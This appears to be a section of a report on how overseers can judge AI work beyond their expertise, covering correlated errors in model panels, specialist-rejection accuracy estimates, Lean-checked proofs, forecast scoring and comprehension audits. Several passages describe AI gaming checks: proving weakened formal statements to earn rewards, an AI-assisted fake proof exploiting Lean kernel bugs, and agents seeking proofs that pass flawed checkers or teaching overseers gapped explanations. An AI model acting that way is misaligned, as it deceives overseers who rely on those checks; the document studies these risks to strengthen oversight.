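Findings differ on whether a panel does better than its best member. In Kohli's tests, the best single model matched or beat the majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong option. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so someone who could recognise the right answer would nearly always have found it among the models' answers. By contrast, *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product descriptions for online shops, found that a panel of 21 judges beat every single member, even though the panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges.

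These results are compatible, because a vote helps when the members are about equally good but does worse than the best member when they are not. To use the best model instead of a vote, an overseer has to know which one it is, and the researchers knew this only because they had the correct answers. When nobody has the answers, a vote at least keeps the overseer from relying on the worst model by accident.

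The evidence is mixed on whether choosing models from different companies gives more independent opinions. The correlation between errors in *SynthAVE* was 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 across families. Kohli found a much smaller gap, 0.44 against 0.39, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. For Hossain and colleagues' leading models, the company made almost no difference. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) similarly concludes that a shared origin in training doesn't predict shared errors. Small models share errors too. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 30 rough numerical estimates from different models were equivalent to 1.65 independent ones.

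Mixing strong and weak models produced more varied errors. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones, which raised the panel's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. On one set of questions, the mixed panel also had the most accurate vote, at 71%. On the other, it scored 91.5%, while the three strongest models from different companies scored 93.3%. Greater independence is therefore useful only if it doesn't reduce accuracy too much.

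An overseer can find out which models differ by testing them on questions with known answers and calculating how correlated their errors are. Kohli found that this correlation stabilizes after about 200 questions. The method works for questions in a single field. The water utility could use it for corrosion chemistry, but would struggle to find 200 solved problems that combine chemistry, housing and child health. In case 3, there are no known answers to test on, so the overseer would have to rely on a correlation measured on easier questions. That figure could be too low for hard questions, since a hard question may have one plausible wrong answer that every model gives.

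### Human experts who are wrong together

People in the same profession can share mistakes just as thoroughly. An online shop can test which of two page designs sells more by showing each one to a random half of its visitors, which is called an A/B test. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, asked 15 people with at least two years' experience of running such tests to predict the winners of 50 real ones from pictures of the pages. They were right 48.5% of the time overall and 49.3% of the time when they felt confident. The majority view did no better and was right on 24 of the 50.

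The practitioners agreed with each other far more than with the results. The correlation between their answers was 0.54, so the 15 of them were equivalent to about 1.8 independent experts. Similarly, 16 votes from one AI model were equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.6 independent votes. Panels that used different models or different instructions agreed closely with each other but only weakly with the real outcomes. Dooskin's explanation is that practitioners and models have learned the same folk wisdom about what makes a good page.

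There are two reasons for caution. Dooskin's company sells AI predictions of these tests, so it gains if human experts look poor, though the paper reports that its own AI system is barely better than chance unless it skips low-confidence cases. The sample was also harder than ordinary work. The original page had won half of the 50 tests, but only 30 of the 152 tests with a statistically clear result in the library they came from. Practitioners usually design the new page according to the same beliefs that the 15 experts held, so a sample with many failed new pages includes many cases where those beliefs were wrong. The experts might do better on a typical set of tests. Even so, the study suggests that in case 1 a second domain peer with the same training may add little to the first.

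### Asking each specialist about one field

Specialists from different fields are less likely to share a folk theory, but none of them can answer a question that might belong to any of their fields. They can still rule answers out, as the cardiologist does in the example from Yin and colleagues, who found a way to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such verdicts. Their method needs questions with a fixed list of K possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. For every question, the overseer picks one specialist at random and asks only whether the answer lies in that person's field. A "yes" gives the full answer, but most verdicts will be "no", which rules out one option.

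The overseer then compares the rulings with the AI system's answers. Let A be the system's accuracy, which the overseer wants to know, and let q be the share of "no" verdicts that leave the system's answer standing. A "no" contradicts the system only if the system is wrong and has chosen the very option that the specialist rejected. The system is wrong with probability 1 − A. Because the overseer picked the specialist at random, the rejected option is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones, so it matches the system's wrong answer with probability 1/(K − 1). This gives

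1 − q = (1 − A)/(K − 1)

and therefore

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, if 90% of the rejections do not rule out the system's answer, its accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. The 90% figure would greatly overstate its accuracy, because when the system's answer is wrong, two out of three rejections rule out a different option.

A rejection carries less information than a full answer, so the overseer needs 1 + (K − 2)/A rejections in place of each full answer to get an equally precise estimate, where K is the number of options and A is the system's accuracy. At 70% accuracy, that is about 3.9 rejections with four options and about 27 with twenty. With twenty options, fewer than 2% of the rejections would contradict the system, and the estimate depends on counting those rare cases. The method is therefore practical for a handful of fields, but it needs a large number of rejections for an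 agent that spans dozens.

The formula is also sensitive to specialists' mistakes, especially when there are many options. If one "no" in a hundred wrongly rules out the correct answer, the formula would give a system whose true accuracy is 70% an estimate of 68% with four options, but only 57% with twenty. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that real experts may be biased or unsure and that their fields may overlap, and point to more complicated versions of the method that allow for this.

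They tested the method on two tasks that resemble divided expertise. In one, an AI system read Japanese companies' financial reports and assigned each company to one of 16 industries. In the other, it sorted medical abstracts by type of disease. The table shows the estimated accuracy, with the typical standard error in brackets.

| Task | Full answers only | Rejections only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
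| Finance, 496 reports | 19% (±7) | 11% (±16) | 18% (±7) |
| Finance, 3,269 reports | 22% (±3) | 27% (±6) | 23% (±3) |
| Medical abstracts | 70% (±1) | 69% (±1) | 70% (±1) |

Rejections alone worked well for the medical abstracts and badly for the smaller finance set, as the formula predicts for a task with many options and low accuracy. Combining both kinds of verdict, with more weight on the more precise one, gave the smallest errors in all three rows, though the gain was slight. Yin and colleagues also used their estimates to guide an automated search for better ways of combining AI models, and the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three tests. An overseer could therefore use verdicts from people who can't do the whole task to improve an AI system as well as grade it.

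No specialist took part in these experiments, however. The researchers generated every "yes" and "no" from the known answers, so the tests confirm the arithmetic but do not measure how reliably a real cardiologist can say that a disease lies outside cardiology.

The method also measures average accuracy over many questions, so an overseer who learns that an agent is right 70% of the time still doesn't know whether a particular plan is among the 30% it gets wrong. For a single important question, the overseer could ask all K specialists and find the answer by elimination, provided the list of options is complete.

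That condition holds in case 1 but often fails in case 2. Yin and colleagues suggest using their method to find software faults by asking the engineer responsible for each component whether the fault is there. Some faults arise only when two sound components interact, and then every engineer can truthfully say "no". The lead in Washington's water was a fault of this kind. The formula also overstates the AI system's accuracy on such questions. With four components, it would give 25% even though every option on the list was wrong.

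The overseer's one way to notice the problem is to track how often the specialists say "yes". If the answer to each question lies in exactly one of four fields, a specialist picked at random should say "yes" a quarter of the time. A rate of only 20% over many questions would suggest that about one answer in five lies in none of the four fields, unless the specialists are failing to recognise their own cases. The overseer could then put a sample of the questions to all four specialists and look for any that all four reject. This check fails in case 3, because a specialist who can't recognise the right answer within their own field can't reliably answer "yes" or "no".

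## Machine-checked proofs and scored forecasts from deployed AI systems

A computer check or a measurement can sometimes show which answer is right when no specialist can tell. AI systems already produce a lot of work that we can check by computer or against later events, so we can see how far an overseer gets without expert help. The largest batch so far is in mathematics.

### The OpenAI mathematics release

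On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial solutions to 372 open problems from seventeen branches of mathematics. No mathematician is expert in all seventeen, so even within this one discipline, no single person has the expertise to judge all the manuscripts.

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and it made progress on roughly one in eleven. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counted 63% of those as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The average result took about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly cost $100 to $1,000. Refereeing a result can easily cost more. One manuscript, on a limit to how irregularly the prime numbers can be spaced, is 199 pages long.

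The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated the argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 other manuscripts that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics. The low rate of 17 faulty manuscripts out of 722 partly reflects how little of the work people had read after four days.

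The withdrawals also show that the 722 manuscripts aren't independent pieces of evidence. For example, one manuscript settles whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, but its proof fails if either of two other new results from the same release fails.

About 45% of the papers came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. None of the three withdrawn papers did.

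### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

In Lean, a mathematician or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, leaving no gaps. A part of the program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier theorems. The kernel works the same way whoever wrote the proof and however strange the idea behind it, so a proof that no human could follow is in principle no harder for it to check than a student's exercise.

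Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, lists questions that people still have to ask, especially about code written by AI. One is whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The post gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but lets a, b and c be any natural numbers. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement because it is grammatical.

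That mistake would do little harm, since the kernel would not accept a proof of a false statement. Mistakes that make a theorem easier are more dangerous. Suppose someone restricted Fermat's theorem to whole numbers n that are greater than 2 and less than 3. No such numbers exist, so the statement would be vacuously true and anyone could prove it. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), which comes with Lean proofs for nine conjectures that a model settled, warns that a formalisation can compile even if it contains an impossible condition like this one or proves something weaker than intended. If developers reward a model whenever the kernel accepts its proof, they also reward it for easier statements, unless somebody checks the statements themselves.

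In the OpenAI release, the gap between paper and code was often easy to see. Xena reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said otherwise, and seems to have published some formalisations before they were complete. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points to another manuscript whose theorem requires a two-dimensional object, a requirement the formal version omits. OpenAI's own documentation mentions the omission.

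This is close to treatment verifiability. A reader can see exactly which formal theorem the model proved, as a car owner can see which repair the garage made, but neither can tell from this alone whether it was the right theorem or the right repair. The Lech certificate, for example, does not cover the whole conjecture, and a reader who assumed it did would be like a customer who pays for a new engine and gets an adjustment. The mathematician does have an advantage over the car owner, because the formal statement is usually much shorter than the proof, and someone who knows the field and Lean can read it.

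How much a person has to check depends on the definitions. The formal statement of the 199-page result about primes takes nine lines and uses a definition from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check carefully. Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging there. But Mathlib doesn't yet contain every definition that mathematicians need. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of new code, according to Xena. Axiom, an AI company, has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what that theorem means, and the Xena post's writer hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked all the difficult definitions.

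The same author considers the proof by Axiom's system the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right. This makes sense for a statement that a list is complete, because if a bad definition left a group off the list, that group would be a counterexample and no proof could succeed. The proof is weaker evidence that a definition isn't accidentally too broad, since a list with extra entries is easier to prove complete.

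A theorem's name does not show what has been proved. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement and call it "TheRiemannHypothesis", or quietly redefine the natural numbers and then prove something that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

Another question in the Xena post is whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean accepts it. Checking this requires no mathematical judgment but can require a very large computer. When Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean code proving Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked the post's author to look at them. The author tried to compile the code in a sandbox, because untested AI-written code could in theory delete files, but soon ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent the author a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled. Few overseers own such a machine, but renting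 one is far easier than finding someone who can read 13 million lines of code.

A certificate also doesn't verify the prose that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up. They show that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any computational problem. This doesn't put the theorem in doubt. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, lists a version of the Navier–Stokes result among the theorems people have formalised, and a correct formal proof of a correctly stated theorem is enough, even if the paper has errors. But an overseer should rely only on the formal statement,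 not on the summary, remarks or suggested applications around it.

### Objections to proofs that nobody reads

In 1979, the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a proof becomes knowledge only through a social process in which mathematicians read, criticise and use it. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton apply this argument to OpenAI's release, which they compare to industrial pollution. They put the number of machine-checked papers at 162, well below the 290 theorems that Xena counts as having some Lean code. They also raise three objections that would apply whatever the number.

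One problem is specification, meaning whether the definitions are right. DeMillo and Lipton's example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it has twice as many of each, which gives 4, and a picture frame gives 0. Euler couldn't exclude such shapes in 1750 because the concepts he needed didn't exist yet, and mathematicians took about a hundred more years to settle the definition. An AI system that misreads a conjecture could likewise produce a valid proof of the wrong statement.

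This is the most serious objection, and the 38 incomplete formalisations support it. But the same difficulty affects proofs on paper, where a vague definition is easier to miss. A formal proof at least requires someone to write the definition down. DeMillo and Lipton go further and predict that for truly interesting theorems the revision of definitions will never end, so formal provers will always report failure. Results from 2026 already contradict this prediction.

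The regress objection is that the checker itself needs checking. DeMillo and Lipton argue that to accept a Lean proof, a mathematician must trust the language model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the Lean compiler and the engineers who wrote the kernel. But nobody needs to trust the model's reasoning, because the kernel checks the finished proof however it was produced, and a bad translation of the proof would fail that check. The check wouldn't catch a bad translation of the statement, but that is the specification problem again. DeMillo and Lipton also cite the withdrawn manuscripts as evidence that the automated process is fragile, although Lean had never checked them.

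But the kernel itself can be wrong. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open question about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. Three days after the disproof was published, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The Lean team posted a fix an hour later.

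The fake proof had also passed nanoda, a separate checker written by another programmer. DeMillo and Lipton attribute this to blind spots that the two checkers shared. De Moura says instead that nanoda did perform the check that Lean's kernel lacked, and that the proof passed because the version used was a week old and had an unrelated bug, since fixed. A third checker, lean4lean, did share the kernel's bug, because its author had copied that part of the official design. Independent programming therefore protected against the same mistake only where the design wasn't copied, much as human advisers who repeat each other don't catch each other's errors.

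The fake proof exploited both bugs at once, which would be very unlikely if proofs hit bugs only at random. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggests that models are now strong enough to find such bugs themselves. An overseer who uses two checkers therefore can't multiply their failure rates to estimate how often both will accept a false proof, because a capable agent may look for a proof that gets past both.

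DeMillo and Lipton add that one false theorem in a shared library would be a disaster, because anything can be proved from a contradiction. The logic is right, but in practice people can repair the checker and run every old proof through it again, whereas no one could redo a century of human refereeing.

Their remaining objection is about usefulness. They argue that a machine-checked proof nobody can read gives a single bit of information, "verified" or "not verified", and leaves out the ideas that would help mathematicians solve other problems. This is a serious objection for anyone who wants to learn from a proof, but an overseer may want only that one bit. If the water utility had a formal proof that its control software can never open two particular valves at the same time, the operators would be safer even if none of them understood the proof. An engineer would still need to confirm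 that the proof covered the right two valves.

In *Human skepticism and formal verification*, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman (2026) raises a more moderate worry, that his own belief in results verified by Lean is basically an appeal to authority. He follows the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes in seeing a proof as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who gives in only when compelled, and he regards Lean as a mechanised sceptic. But by the standard he thinks mathematicians should hold themselves to, he doesn't know that a theorem is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

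Friedman is right about what mathematical understanding takes, but an overseer of an agent with no peers can't meet his standard and has to rely on some authority. Lean is an unusually good one because anyone can inspect how it works and rerun its checks, and a confident tone doesn't influence it. Unlike Friedman's teachers, though, it can't ask an unexpected question, because its kernel only tests whether each step follows. A teacher might ask why the theorem needs a certain condition and discover that the student has misunderstood the problem.

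### The committee that checked the Yang–Mills proof

Experts did ask such questions about OpenAI's proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, which underlies physicists' account of the strong nuclear force. OpenAI's model proved that the pure quantum version of the theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object, and OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross. The committee was still at work on 3 November, when its statement in the series *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) described the task as making sure that the definitions and the problem statement matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and that the formal version agreed with the informal one. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, reported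 that the 1,147-page written proof would have to wait until after the release of the Lean version.

By 25 November, the committee had accepted the result, but not in the form it first received. Douglas and colleagues say that the formal theorem was initially "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI's model had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. They also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on.

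This kind of weakness is dangerous because Lean will accept a proof of a weaker theorem than the one intended. Only people who knew what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory could notice it, but they didn't need to invent the proof or vouch for each step, because the computer had done that. The machine check had reduced a problem that was perhaps in case 3, where no human can fully judge the work, to a question about definitions that human experts could judge. For most of the October release, by contrast, nobody had systematically compared the formal statements with their intended meanings by mid-November, although the Xena post saw no reason to expect the statements to fail that comparison.

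It would be hard to give every result the same treatment. The Yang–Mills committee, made up of leading figures, spent weeks on one theorem and faced criticism for holding the material back while it worked. It eventually released everything else OpenAI had sent, marked as unassessed, and said it wouldn't delay future releases until physicists had agreed on a policy.

Less famous projects have used smaller audits. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem* (2026), AI agents wrote all the Lean code for a result in quantum complexity theory. One of the mathematicians behind the original paper then joined the project team to read the main theorem and every definition it rests on. This reading can be manageable even when the project is large. Qiu and colleagues describe a theorem about random motion that depends on 227 definitions and results, and a pruning tool selected 14 of them for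 people to read.

AI could do some of the comparing too. Qiu and colleagues tested six language models on 197 pairs of informal and formal statements from 18 real Lean projects. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, classified 82.7% of the pairs correctly, while always answering "they don't match" would have scored 56%. Another OpenAI model proposed the answer key, and a human decided only the cases it marked as uncertain, so mistakes shared by the two models would inflate the score. Even if the score is accurate, an error on about one in six pairs is too many for an overseer who wants to skip the human reading, but the model is good enough for deciding which statements people should read first.

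*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie and Ye, 2026) describes a related method for results with no automatic test. AI proposes specific errors in a solution, and the system then checks each proposed error repeatedly, on the assumption that confirming a particular mistake is easier than finding one. When allowed to reject at most 5% of valid solutions, the system removed 52% of the invalid solutions on one set of mathematics problems and 34% on another. A specially trained version removed 83% and 41%. Experts still had to read all the remaining solutions.

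### Forecasts and rebuilt games

People can check some outputs against later events, without a formal statement. If an AI model forecasts a hurricane's path, anyone can compare the forecast with the storm's actual path a few days later.

Scoring a forecast of a hurricane's track takes very little expertise. If the official forecast misses the storm's position by 200 miles and the AI forecast misses it by 140, the AI's error is 30% smaller. The scorer doesn't need to know how the model works, or even how hurricanes work, so the comparison would be just as clear if the model were far better than any human meteorologist.

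Scoring forecasts can also encourage honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance that a storm will reach a city, and an overseer grades it by the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better. Saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, saying 50% gives 0.25, and saying 100% gives 0.30. A forecaster that cares about its score therefore does best by stating the probability it believes. The overseer gets this benefit without checking any of the reasoning.

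Hundreds of forecasts from one season may provide only as much evidence as a few dozen independent ones, because forecasts for the same storm tend to share their errors. A model with a good average can also get the next forecast wrong, particularly for a storm unlike those in its record. And a weather model is expert in only one field. A water plan from a broader agent may contain a few predictions that are as easy to score, but the rest of its advice would be harder to judge.

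Old computer games provide a different way to check an AI agent's work. Hobbyists have long tried to recover the games' source code, the readable instructions that programmers wrote, from the finished programs. The job suits AI agents because a computer can compare the result with the original. In the strictest form of the work, hobbyists compile the rebuilt code into machine instructions and check for any difference from those in the original game. A perfect match proves that the rebuilt code does what the original does, and a person who can't program can see that it matches.

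But people usually want source code so that they can understand and change it, and a perfect match doesn't show that the code is readable. An agent could match every instruction and still use meaningless names throughout. A copy that only has to behave like the original is harder to judge, because it can pass a thousand tests and still fail in a situation they didn't cover.

| Output | What the check compares | What people still have to judge |
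|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Each step with the rules of logic | Whether the statement is the intended one |
| Hurricane track | The forecast position with the actual one | Whether to evacuate |
| Rebuilt game | The compiled code with the original program | Whether the code is readable |
| Lead levels at named taps | The prediction with a laboratory's measurement | Whether the taps are the right ones, and how much lead is too much |

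The left-hand column can contain work from case 1, 2 or 3, because none of these checks depends on how the agent reached its answer. An overseer may still need a domain peer for the right-hand column.

### Advice that never gets a score

Goldman hoped that novices could judge experts by waiting until the experts' claims could be checked. A hurricane forecast can be checked within days, but a lot of advice takes much longer to check or can never be checked.

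The simplest obstacle to scoring an agent's forecasts is the time it takes. Harm from childhood lead exposure can appear years later, and by then the agent's developer will have replaced the model many times. Forecasts of rare events also take a long time to test. Suppose an agent says that a new treatment plant has a 1% chance of a serious failure each year, and a critic says 5%. Ten years without a failure are 90% likely if the agent is right and 60% likely if the critic is, so such a record would multiply the odds in the agent's favour by only 1.5.

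One-off decisions are a separate problem because the overseer sees only the result of the choice it made. If the city adopts the new disinfectant and lead levels stay low, nobody learns what would have happened under the old one. The utility could switch a randomly chosen half of its districts first and compare them with the rest. But a city can't use this method to decide whether to build a reservoir or merge with a neighbouring utility.

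An agent's warning can also be hard to score because, unlike a hurricane forecast, it can lead people to prevent what it predicts. If an agent warns that the disinfectant will dissolve lead and the utility drops the plan, the lead never dissolves, and the outcome doesn't show whether the warning was right. An overseer who scored only outcomes would give the agent no credit for its most valuable advice. The utility could still test the warning on a length of old pipe in a laboratory, but it would have to decide whether that pipe is enough like the ones in the street.

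No outcome would settle some questions, such as how much a city should spend to spare a few children a small risk. An agent could predict what voters would approve or what a court would allow, and evaluators could score those predictions against what happens. The scores would show how well the agent understands voters and courts, but not whether the city chose well.

An overseer can often break a recommendation into pieces and score the ones that allow it. The water plan could include predicted lead levels for next month, which can be checked soon, as well as the estimate of illness avoided over thirty years. This is worth doing, but it makes it tempting to judge the whole recommendation by its scored pieces. Developers may well have improved the unscored advice least, and Christiano's worry about societies that pursue whatever is easy to measure applies most directly to that advice.

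### Asking people to explain the work

When work can't be checked by a computer or scored against later events, the overseer could at least find out whether anyone understands it. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed doing this through comprehension audits of AI research that AI systems largely carry out themselves. Independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of work, and the work would stop if those people couldn't explain it.

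The problem is already visible inside AI companies. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that by August 2026 its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that it does most of a task after a broad request while a person supervises and approves the result. The person can do that without understanding the result. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that he barely looks at raw code anymore. Bodkin and colleagues also analysed leading open-source AI projects and found that people were producing more code but commenting less per line, with the lowest rates for accounts that run automated agents. Relying on AI may also make people less able to check it. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at finding errors.

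An auditor would choose a complete piece of work of any size, such as an experiment and its conclusion, or a change in how the company trains its model. Hundreds of AI agents might have contributed to it. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results would have to explain it without help from AI. They would need to thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and the process that produced it, and know the main findings well. A team could appeal against a failure, but a unit that failed repeatedly would lose its permission to release anything and might have to undo earlier releases.

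Because auditors examine only a sample, they are much more likely to catch a widespread failure than an isolated one. If a team doesn't understand 20% of its work, ten random audits have an 89% chance of including at least one piece of work it doesn't understand. If the figure is 2%, the chance is 18%. Bodkin and colleagues also expect the threat of an audit to make people check more carefully beforehand, and cite earlier research in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did so.

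DeMillo and Lipton want something similar in mathematics. They challenge AI companies to pick one important theorem, submit it to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone who can defend the definitions and answer questions from the floor. A company that presented broken results would damage its reputation, and that risk would work a little like liability. OpenAI could hardly do this for all 722 manuscripts. But for a machine-checked theorem, the representative would mainly need to explain what the formal statement means and why it is the right one, which is much easier than explaining the proof.

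The weak point of these proposals is that people can understand an argument that is wrong. Engineers understood the case for chloramines in Washington, but they didn't know a fact about old pipes that the case left out. An AI agent could teach its overseers a clear explanation with the same gap. If the water utility asked its staff to explain, without the agent's help, why the cheapest legal dose won't release lead in old houses, people who had read only the agent's summary would probably fail. Anyone who passed might be repeating what the agent had told them, so the auditor would do well to ask them how they would find out if the agent were wrong.
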